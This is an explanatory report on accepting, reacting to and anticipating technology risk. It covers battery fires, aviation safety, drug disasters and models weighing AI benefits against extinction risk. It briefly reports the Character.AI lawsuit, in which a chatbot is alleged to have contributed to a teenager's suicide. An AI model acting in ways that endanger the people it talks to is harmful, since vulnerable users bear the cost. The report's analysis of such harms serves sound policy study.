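# Accepting, reacting to and anticipating technology risk, and where AI development stands

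## The three stances and how to tell them apart

Technology risk is the chance that a machine, material, piece of software or other human-designed product will cause harm. Those responsible for such a risk can accept it (the non-reactive stance), respond once harm has appeared (the reactive stance), or look for it and act beforehand (the proactive stance). Manufacturers, insurers, airlines and regulators all use some version of this distinction, but they draw the lines in different places and often use the same word for different things. "Proactive", for example, has at least three meanings in writing on risk and planning.

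A stance depends on what someone does about a risk, so a chief executive who loses sleep over the danger of fire but changes nothing has accepted that risk.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose a company has designed a new lithium battery for electric bicycles. The battery stores a lot of energy in a small case, and a dented or badly made cell may overheat and catch fire. The battery is therefore a hazard, something that can cause harm, whether or not it ever does. The harm would be a burnt hallway or an injured rider.

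People easily confuse a hazard with its consequences. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes a hazard as a "dormant potential for harm" and gives the example of a fifteen-knot wind. The wind improves take-off and landing if it blows straight down the runway, but if it blows across, it can make an aircraft unstable and push it off the side. The crosswind is the hazard, and the runway excursion is the consequence. The distinction matters because people can act before harm occurs only if they first identify the hazard separately from what it might do. For example, an airport can close a runway because of a crosswind on a day when no aircraft has had an accident.

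Risk joins the chance of harm to how bad the harm would be. In the simplest arithmetic,

expected harm = probability of the harmful event × severity of the harm.

If two million of the batteries are in use and one in a million catches fire each year, the company should expect two fires a year. At $50,000 of damage per fire, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A better cell that halves the number of fires, or a fire-resistant case that halves the damage from each, would cut this to $50,000. But expected loss doesn't capture every difference between risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 million apartment fire also comes to $100,000, and few people would regard the two situations as alike.

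Businesses often use a narrower idea of risk. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024), an interview study of nine practitioners in British finance, treats risk as the effect of an uncertain event on a firm's goals. Under that definition, a stranger's burns count only to the extent that they set the firm back. The wider sense, harm to anyone, is the one that matters for public policy.

Engineers seldom know the probability of a new failure precisely, which is what uncertainty means here. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, report that analysts working from the same experiments can reach estimates of the risk from furans and dioxins, two families of toxic chemicals, that differ 1,600-fold depending on their assumptions. An equal spread in the battery estimate would put the yearly toll anywhere between two fires and 3,200. There is also a deeper kind of ignorance,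 in which nobody has thought of the danger at all. Such dangers are commonly called "unknown unknowns". Marchant and Stevens give the example of chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases whose damage to the ozone layer conventional analysis had not anticipated.

In this literature, ex ante means before the harmful event and ex post means after it. A laboratory test that drives a nail through a battery cell is ex ante. A recall after a battery has burned down a house is ex post for that house but ex ante for the owners of batteries that have not yet failed. Much of the difficulty in sorting real cases arises because the same measure can be both.

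### Two questions

The three stances differ in whether an actor responds to a risk and, if so, whether the response is prompted by harm that has happened or by evidence that comes before it. An actor with a non-reactive stance takes no measures against a risk, before or after it causes harm. An actor with a reactive stance acts only after the risk has caused harm, and uses that harm as the evidence for what to do. An actor with a proactive stance looks for a risk and acts on it before it causes harm.

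The battery company could take any of the three stances. If it is non-reactive, it sells the battery, a few units catch fire, and it keeps selling the same design. The risk stays the same whether the company weighed the fires against the cost of a redesign and found them tolerable or never thought about fire.

If the company is reactive, it also puts the battery on sale. Then a garage burns down. Investigators take the remains apart and trace the fire to a thin plastic layer inside the cell, which tears when the battery is knocked. The company recalls that model and thickens the layer. It learned of the flaw only after the fire, but what it learned is sound because the failure happened in real use and investigators could find the cause.

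If the company is proactive, its engineers crush, puncture, overheat and overcharge the cells before the launch. Some cells burn in the test chamber, so the company thickens the layer, adds a circuit that cuts the current when the temperature rises, and perhaps delays the launch. The evidence comes from tests, before a fire destroys anyone's garage. But the tests are only as good as the engineers' guesses about how riders will treat the battery, and they won't reveal the effects of a kind of misuse that nobody tried.

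Even the careful company keeps some risk, because the cut-off circuit will fail now and then. The risk left once all chosen safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and a company that takes no further measures against it is accepting it. A company may also search hard for a danger, quantify it, and decide to leave it alone. Its stance toward that risk is still non-reactive, because it took no measures against it.

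### Other schemes, and the same words with other meanings

The division into accepting, reacting and anticipating has no agreed originator. Several similar schemes exist, and the closest is managers' distinction between proactive and reactive risk management. In McGee's summary of the management literature, proactive risk management means recognising and addressing risks in advance, and reactive risk management means dealing with them as they materialise. Scholars mostly regard the two as complementary, and some think reaction becomes more important as the environment becomes more uncertain. Acceptance appears elsewhere in the same literature, as one of four responses an organisation can choose after identifying and assessing a risk. The other three are avoiding the activity, mitigating the risk and transferring it, for example by buying insurance. Adding acceptance to the proactive and reactive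 categories covers firms that do nothing either before or after a risk materialises, which those two categories leave out.

Marchant and Stevens instead use a grid to sort the tools for governing new technologies by timing and by how far each tool lets a technology go ahead. They give an example of where each tool might lead.

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
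| Ex post | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (an autonomous vehicle accident) |

Risk analysis means estimating a risk from the available science and then reducing it to an acceptable or cost-effective level. Precaution means delaying or restricting a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it. Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. The authors want to combine the four in proportions that depend on the stakes, and they say the case for acting before harm occurs is much stronger where the harm would be serious and irreversible. In 2017 they put artificial intelligence under resilience because they judged its gravest dangers "diffuse and distant", so its classification depends heavily on an estimate made at that time. More recently, *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) applies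 the same four-part division to jobs and argues that forecasts of which occupations AI will affect need to be paired with measures that respond after the effects appear.

The upper row of the grid corresponds to the proactive stance. The lower row corresponds only roughly to the reactive stance, because institutions can prepare for resilience long before any harm occurs. No cell includes the option of doing nothing. The grid also distinguishes permissive tools from prohibitive ones, which the three stances do not. For example, a company that tests its battery and then sells it is using a permissive tool, while a regulator who bans the battery until testing is complete is using a prohibitive one, but both are proactive.

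Aviation safety managers have long divided their work into reactive, proactive and predictive, but these categories do not match the three stances. They differ in how serious an event must be before anyone starts collecting information. Reactive work starts from accidents and serious incidents. Proactive work starts from minor events, voluntary reports, audits and surveys. Predictive work needs no triggering event, because analysts search data from ordinary flights for signs of trouble. For the battery, the three would be an inquiry into a burnt pack, a hotline for customers whose packs feel hot, and a stream of temperature readings from every pack on the road. Proactive and predictive work both belong to this report's proactive stance. The aviation scheme has no category for acceptance, although ICAO lists risk acceptance as a component of safety risk management.

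ICAO's 2018 manual simplified the classification. It gives two main methods for identifying hazards, reactive and proactive, and mentions separately that data analysis can reveal adverse trends and support predictions about emerging hazards. On its page for the manual's second chapter, ICAO also labels individual tools. It describes a method that gives past events a risk score as reactive, and one that searches a whole system for hazards as proactive. A third, built for accident investigation, can be used reactively or proactively. ICAO applies these labels to methods, and one airline would normally use several methods.

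Older schemes from management and planning use similar words for different attitudes. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, described four styles of leadership that the management theorist Russell Ackoff set out in a 1974 book: inactivism, reactivism, preactivism and interactivism. The management blog Eight to Late (2015) quotes Ackoff on when each is appropriate. Inactivism suits people when events are already moving in the right direction fast enough, and preactivism suits them when the direction is right but the pace is too slow. Reactivism suits those who dislike where things are heading and would rather stay where they are or go back. Interactivism is for people who won't settle for the past, the present or the likely future. Ackoff's inactivist resembles someone who accepts a risk, but his reactivist prefers the past and need not have suffered any accident.

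Another variant comes from the French foresight scholar Michel Godet, whose work informs IWEPS's *Quelles attitudes possibles face à l'avenir ?* In Godet's usage, a preactive planner anticipates several possible futures and prepares for them, while a proactive planner tries to bring about a preferred one. A company that crushes cells before a launch is preactive in this sense. Anyone comparing texts from different fields has to check how each author uses "proactive".

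### Hard cases

Some measures seem to belong to two stances at once, and they are a fair test of the definitions.

Suppose a parliament passes a law that makes the manufacturer pay for fire damage before any of the new batteries has burned. Marchant and Stevens class liability as ex post because courts mostly award money for harm that has already occurred, though they note that people exposed to a dangerous substance sometimes sue over the increased risk before they fall ill. They also credit liability with deterrence, and a manufacturer that fears a lawsuit may thicken the plastic layer before the first fire. It is therefore clearer to classify the people involved than the law itself. The parliament was proactive because it acted on a forecast. The court that orders compensation is reactive. The manufacturer is proactive if the prospect of being sued makes it improve the design, and non-reactive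 if it changes nothing. If the only law is an old general rule on negligence and the parliament has never considered batteries, legislators who then wait to see what the courts find have chosen to react.

A fire brigade is harder to classify, because the city buys engines and trains crews in advance, but the crews turn out only when something is burning. Marchant and Stevens class resilience as ex post for a similar reason. People can plan it beforehand, but they carry it out, and spend most of the resources, after harm has begun. Yet a brigade also lowers risk in advance, since it greatly reduces how much each fire destroys, even though it does little about the number of fires. It therefore seems better to classify a measure by when the city decides on it than by when the crews respond. A city is proactive about lithium fires if it equips its crews for them before it has had one. It was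 reactive about fire in general if it founded its brigade the year after half the town burned down, and the crew at the scene is reactive about the fire it is fighting.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a battery starts to smoke in a warehouse and a worker drops it into a bucket of sand before anyone is hurt, that is a near miss. If the company redesigns the cell the following week, the aviation industry would tend to class the redesign as reactive. ICAO puts the investigation of both incidents and accidents under its reactive method, and keeps "proactive" for lower-consequence events and data on how processes perform. Judged by what prompted it, the redesign is proactive, because the harm has not happened. This classification is more useful, since the main drawback of the reactive stance is having to wait for harm, and here the company acted before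 any occurred.

The aviation usage is still partly right, because the proactive stance includes looking for hazards. A company that just happens to hear about the bucket of sand has met only half of the definition. In its guidance on human performance, ICAO observes that organisations more often collect detailed safety data only after an accident, an incident or a close call, although they could collect it from daily operations. An organisation that learns only from close calls depends on luck to have one before it has an accident.

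The last case is a rule that follows one firm's accident and protects everyone else. Firm A's battery burns down a garage, and the regulator orders every maker to thicken the plastic layer. Firm B has never had a fire. The rule is reactive for the regulator, who answers for all the batteries in the country, because the risk had already caused harm. Firm B's customers, however, were protected in advance. Firm B itself is proactive if it read the report on the garage and changed its cells before anyone told it to. ICAO recommends reading reports of other organisations' accidents, particularly to small organisations that have few events of their own to study. If firm B only changed its cells when ordered to, the order is evidence of the regulator's stance but only weak evidence of firm B's.

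A stance belongs to an actor facing a particular risk at a particular time, so one organization can hold all three at once. In a single month, the battery company may puncture cells to test next year's model for fire risk, recall a charger that has given several people electric shocks, and ignore complaints that the case scratches skin. It is then proactive about fire, reactive about shocks and non-reactive about scratches. After the first garage fire, the company can no longer be proactive about that fault in that model, though it can be in the next one. Calling a company or a government "reactive" without naming the risk ignores that its conduct may vary a good deal from one risk to another.

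### Proactive, precautionary and proactionary

Two principles with similar names instead concern how strong the evidence must be before anyone restricts a technology and who has to supply it.

The precautionary principle is the view that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Governments adopted a mild form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. In 1998, a group of supporters meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin wrote a stronger version, which drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Many more formulations have appeared since. Marchant and Stevens complain that most advocates have declined to say how much uncertainty should trigger the principle, or what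 evidence would satisfy it.

Precautionary measures taken before any harm are by definition one kind of proactive measure. A company that finds a fault in the test chamber and corrects it is also being proactive, but not precautionary, because it is acting on good evidence rather than deciding what to do without it. The two also overlap in ordinary risk analysis, where analysts often fill a gap in the data with the highest plausible value. Marchant and Stevens count this as a form of precaution.

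The philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle as a reply to precaution, drawing on an online summit held in 2004 by the Extropy Institute, an organisation devoted to technological progress. *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is valuable, even critical, to humanity, so it places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In More's view, they should count the benefits that would be lost, put known threats ahead of hypothetical ones, and consider restrictive measures only where the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe. A later version divides the idea into nine component principles and still puts freedom to innovate first.

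More's terms are easy to confuse with the three stances. More calls the precautionary principle "reactive", meaning that it is pessimistic about technology and biased toward the status quo, but in risk management precaution is nearly the opposite of reaction. For More, being proactive includes "learning by acting", which can mean selling the product and correcting it as problems appear. Much of that would be reactive if judged by what prompts the action. More's principle still allows foresight, since it asks people to assess risks using the available science before they restrict anything. More would let the new battery go on sale unless someone could show that fires were both likely and severe, while a strict follower of the Wingspread version would hold it back until the company had shown that it was safe. Either could ask for the puncture test first.

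## Accepting the risk

A company or government may take no measures against a risk because it has judged the risk tolerable, has never examined it, objects in principle to interfering, or has concluded that nothing would make a difference. Outsiders see the same inaction in each case, but the reason determines what would lead the company or government to act.

Suppose again that one battery in a million catches fire each year. One manufacturer estimates that rate, prices a thicker plastic layer, and decides that the fires avoided don't justify the cost. This is informed acceptance, and the manufacturer would reconsider if a new estimate put the rate at fifty per million. Another manufacturer has never tested its cells for fire, so it has neglected the risk without deciding whether to accept it. A legislator who believes that buyers should judge for themselves which batteries to keep at home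 accepts the fires on principle, and would vote the same way at fifty per million. A fatalist thinks that cheap lithium batteries will be widely sold whatever any one company or parliament does, and sees no point in estimating the risk. Real positions are often mixed, as in More's proactionary principle, which favours acceptance on principle, but not for every risk.

Fatalism is common in writing about AI. *The future of AI is already written*, by the AI company Mechanize, argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. A reply from the Cosmos Institute objects that this belief excuses people who choose to speed up harmful technologies, and that societies have steered technology before. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg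 and Papyshev, 2025) cites earlier research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which also presented AI as inevitable, though as a reason for governments to lead rather than to give up. Even if Mechanize is right about where technology ends up, its concession about delay undermines the case for doing nothing, because engineers could use a delay of ten years, say, to make a dangerous technology safer.

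### How engineers make acceptance explicit

Engineers accept some residual risk in every design, because each further safeguard tends to achieve less. The Open University illustrates this with a risk of 1 in 1,000. Cutting it to 1 in 10,000 removes 90% of the original risk, and cutting it tenfold again removes another 9%. All later improvements together can remove only the last 1%. At some point the designers stop, and good practice is to record and justify the remaining risk.

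In business, risk retention means that a firm chooses to pay for certain losses itself instead of insuring against them. The battery company might insure against fire claims above $1 million a year and set money aside for everything below that, so its accounts show how much risk it has kept. But a firm can only retain its own losses, so a rider burned in a battery fire still bears the injury even if the company pays compensation.

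Regulators therefore limit the harm a firm may impose on others. The British Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where major accidents are possible, divides risks into three regions. An operator must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, following up-to-date codes and good practice may be enough. A risk between the two is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the operator must demonstrate this for its own site. British regulators first applied the framework to nuclear power, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to other industries.

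*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) describes how nuclear regulators decide what risk to accept. A British operator submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough. The operator has to show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth. American regulators rely more on numbers. They require operators to keep a reactor's annual chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 and its annual chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France's limit for core damage is a tenth of the American one. A hundred reactors exactly at the American limit would have, on average, one core damage accident per century, so the rule explicitly allows for rare accidents.

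Behrens and Özcan studied nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that in all four industries a public agency commonly decides how much risk is acceptable and the company has to prove that it complies. They found that AI developers mostly set their own limits through voluntary commitments, with loosely defined warning signs and responses.

### Starr and the risks people choose

Regulators still need some basis for choosing a limit. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr looked for one in the risks that people already lived with. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so accident records would reveal that balance. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that nobody survives.) For various activities,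 Starr plotted deaths per person-hour of exposure against yearly benefit per person. His best-known result was that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit.

The well-known figure of 1,000 rests on weak evidence. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted the curves to Starr's data. The curve for involuntary risks had four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit, so its position was arbitrary. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. The two lines therefore cross, and the ratio between them depends on where one measures it. Some of the inputs were also very uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American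 per year, while another reasonable method gave Otway and Cohen about $100. They did think that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure affect what risks people accept, but they called any numerical ratio speculative.

A deeper problem with inferring acceptance from statistics is that, as Otway and Cohen noted, the records show the actual level of a risk but not how people perceived it at the time. Motorists who drove a car with a faulty fuel tank for ten years may have accepted the danger or may never have heard of it, and the death rate would be the same either way.

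### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Many people would accept AI's dangers for the sake of its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones works out how large a danger those benefits could justify. He considers an AI that greatly speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone, and asks how long society should run it.

Running the AI for T years raises consumption per person from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Each year also carries a chance δ of human extinction, so the chance of surviving the whole period is e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

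e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets each year from consuming c, and being dead counts as zero. N and ρ multiply everything equally, so they don't affect the best choice of T. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the point at which to stop:

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is now about 6. Society should run the AI as long as v is below g/δ. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

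How fast v rises depends on the shape of u. Jones uses a standard form,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

which becomes ū + log c when γ equals 1. The number γ measures curvature, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and Jones chooses the constant ū so that v equals 6 today.

Suppose that growth is 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, so g/δ is 10. If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 1, then v is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, or when people consume about 55 times as much as they do now. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is about one in three. If γ is 2, then v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction in that time. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance.

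In a second version of the model, all the danger comes at the moment society adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays at 1% or halves.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
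|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth would justify only a 7.1% risk, because a person's wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much that person consumes. Trading a certain 6 for a gamble on 7 is worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything is below one in seven. Ordinary growth would carry people part of the way to 7 anyway, which with Jones's numbers halves the limit to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones points out that this gain is in the same units as the risk of extinction, so it can offset a lot of that risk.

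The answer also depends on how much weight the future gets. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future much less lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if life expectancy stays the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the death rate halves, the limit rises to 91%.

Jones describes the extinction rates of 1% and 2% a year as "completely made up" and doesn't offer these results as a verdict on AI. At 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of life, so society should never switch the AI on. With a γ of 1, one extra percentage point of risk changes the best policy from forty years of use to none. Anyone who cites the model in favour of accepting AI risk needs evidence for the extinction rate, because nobody can knowingly accept a risk that hasn't been measured.

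Jones also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the AI is less dangerous. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added a choice to pause, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause is best in certain cases. Jones's model also assumes that a single planner decides for everyone, which *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if". Jones notes that the poor have more to gain from extra consumption and would accept a larger risk than the rich. A single planner's decision would therefore impose on some people a danger they would have refused.

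### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Bostrom is known for early warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that very high risks can be worth taking. The paper adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Because about 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Bostrom argues that critics who compare it to Russian roulette overlook the patient's existing illness.

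The simplest version takes one line. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. A launch with a chance x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the danger. People die of ordinary causes during each year of delay, so eventually further waiting loses more than it gains. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. Starting from 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years, and starting from 20% it is about eight months. Discounting later years of life, or giving each extra year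 less value than the one before, generally lengthens the delay. In a more detailed version, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full release.

The 97% figure depends on treating all years of life as interchangeable. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The same inequality then holds for a plan that kills 97 of every 100 people and gives the other three 1,400 years each, because those three lives total 4,200 years and 100 ordinary lives total 4,000. Few people would agree to that plan, even if they didn't know whether they would be among the three.

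The comparison with surgery also leaves out the patient's consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that a utilitarian planner makes the decision without regard to the patient's wishes. Living people often care whether humanity continues and whether their children have good lives, and counting only their own years of life leaves out most of that. Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes, such as permanent servitude, could be worse than death, and that medical research might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view could be one component of a fuller ethical theory, and did not claim that it was correct. The paper also includes a disclaimer that it does not advocate any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still reads it as an argument for acceleration and calls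 that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### If a rival will build it anyway

A developer who dislikes these gambles may still argue that refusing them would change nothing, because a rival will build the technology anyway. Someone who argues this is not necessarily a fatalist, since they can believe that humanity as a whole has a choice but that their own company or country does not.

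The argument is good if the rival is more reckless and certain to go ahead. Suppose a careful laboratory would build a dangerous system with a 5% chance of disaster and its rival would build one with a 10% chance. The world is then safer if the careful laboratory builds it first. Bostrom similarly warns that pauses could push the work underground or toward less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. But the argument holds only if joining the race doesn't change those probabilities. If competition makes both laboratories skip tests, and the careful one wins with a system that has a 12% chance of disaster, the world is more dangerous than if the careful laboratory had stayed out.

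Each laboratory can also cite the other as its reason for continuing, and both may be sincere. Each is then determined to continue partly because the other is, and an agreement might weaken that determination. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two countries might temporarily suspend large training runs while inspectors checked that the biggest computing centres were idle. Such a deal could fail if one side cheated, but someone who cites the rival as a reason to accept the risk should still be able to explain why an agreement could not be reached.

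The winner of an AI race would probably take a large share of the profits, while people in countries with no AI industry would share the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks. Developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, but they might lose only some money in a smaller disaster, so they have even less reason to guard against one as carefully as the public would like.

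### The claim that restraint does harm

Accelerationists hold that slowing technology down is itself dangerous. Oldenburg and Papyshev take the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) as their main example. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem and that free markets spread the gains widely. He sees stagnation, fear and excessive regulation as the enemies. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that the manifesto treats concerns about inequality or safety as irrational or ideological, which leaves little room to discuss what restraints might be worthwhile.

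The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a related argument in *Richer is Safer* (1980). He pointed out that between 1870 and 1970 almost every increase in American industrialization and wealth came with greater safety from accidents and disease. If wealth makes people safer, a rule that slows growth may lead to deaths that no accident report will record. This is a serious argument against careless regulation. But wealth and safety may have risen together partly because richer societies could afford stricter rules, and a trend across a whole economy doesn't show that every technology in it was safe. Wildavsky's evidence also comes from a century with no accident that could have ended American society.

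Restraint does have a downside, which can be weighed against its benefit. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of them. With a world population of a little over eight billion, a one-year delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Accelerationists who reject restraint on principle don't have to make this estimate, but one who did might reasonably doubt that a year of safety research would lower the risk that much.

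### Telling informed acceptance from neglect

An outsider can tell informed acceptance from neglect by asking whether anyone has stated what the risk is, how large it is, and who agreed to it. For an American nuclear plant, the risk is damage to the reactor core, the probability is less than 1 in 10,000 per year, and a public regulator agreed to it. A battery company that pays its own fire claims can answer all three questions about its financial risk, but it can't say that riders accepted the risk of burns unless it told them about the danger.

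The size of the risk from AI is hard to establish. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for advanced AI that treat a model as safe because its developer found no problem before release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash would not be enough. The established method they describe is to identify the hazards, then assess each risk, and set and record an acceptable level.

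Agreement is harder still, because nobody can get individual consent from eight billion people. The Open University says scientists should measure risks and society as a whole should decide which ones are tolerable, with no group entitled to a privileged position. In practice, an institution that answers to the people in danger makes that decision, as a nuclear regulator does. An AI company that publishes a report estimating the danger from its own model may have stated the risk and its size, but its directors can't agree to that risk on the public's behalf.

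## Responding after harm appears

A company that has accepted a risk moves to the reactive stance if it acts after somebody gets hurt. A full response has five steps: harm occurs, someone notices it, investigators trace it to a cause, engineers or lawmakers find a remedy, and the remedy reaches everyone who is still exposed.

The battery company had completed four of these steps when it traced the garage fire to a torn plastic layer and thickened the layer. The fifth step is often the slowest. Only new batteries have the thicker layer, and two million old ones are already in people's hallways, so the company also has to find the owners and persuade them to send their batteries back.

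Meanwhile the harm continues. If it arrives at a steady rate,

harm before correction = harm per day × days until the remedy reaches users.

When a product is spreading quickly, the rate of harm rises with the number in use. If the number of batteries in use doubles every three months and the response takes a year, fires will be sixteen times as frequent at the end of the year as at the start. More than half of the year's fires will happen in the last three months.

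### The tools

Liability takes effect when someone who has been harmed sues. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews notes that people often turn to the courts first.

Megan Garcia brought such a suit over Character.AI, a chatbot that plays characters, after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled on motions to dismiss the case. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* The case showed chatbot designers that such a death can lead to an expensive lawsuit, but because it ended without a verdict, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death or what a safe one would have looked like. Lawmakers may provide some of that guidance. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Ketan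 Ramakrishnan writes that American legislatures have begun to consider and pass AI liability statutes, mostly with harms such as chatbot-induced suicides in mind.

Accident investigators look for the cause and leave compensation to others. In aviation, they collect the wreckage and flight recordings, reconstruct what happened, and publish findings that every airline can use. They need access to the evidence and the freedom to investigate any cause it suggests.

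A recall takes a dangerous product out of use. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, which no battery maker can do. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone may keep a copy, so it is impossible to recall them all.

Corrective regulation changes the rules for every maker, including those whose products have hurt nobody. Andrews observes that a legislature usually takes up an issue only after it has headlines and organised advocates, and a disaster provides both.

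### American drug law after two disasters

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide. Doctors had safely used tablets and powder of the drug against streptococcal infections for some time. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the firm's chief chemist found the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the law did not require a toxicity test.

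Massengill made 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" and sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September. On October 11 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison and issued a public warning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard from a New York physician on October 14. When its inspectors reached Massengill, the firm had already sent more than 1,000 telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, blunter message and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. They tracked down 200 salesmen and went through 20,000 sales slips at one business. A woman in East St. Louis told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle, but she had thrown it out of the window, and the inspector found it unbroken in the alley.

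The searchers recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the elixir. Patients had drunk the other six gallons or so, and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died. At the same number of deaths per gallon, the recovered elixir would have killed about 4,200 more people.

The FDA could seize the elixir only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the sale would have been legal. On November 16 the Senate demanded a full account of the affair, according to the FDA. In 1938 Congress passed a stalled bill to replace the drug law of 1906, adding a section on new drugs.

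Scientists learned very little from the deaths. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal. But the deaths created political pressure that forced Congress to act on the bill.

The second disaster was harder to trace. The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. It went on sale in 46 countries, and Vargesson (2015) reports in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that over 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. Doctors did not at first connect the malformations with the drug. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, describes how the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz found the link by sending questionnaires to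 the parents and their doctors. About a fifth of the mothers initially reported taking thalidomide, but half did when Lenz asked again and named the drug. Lenz told Grünenthal of his suspicion on November 15, 1961, and announced it at a medical meeting five days later. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, made the connection independently.

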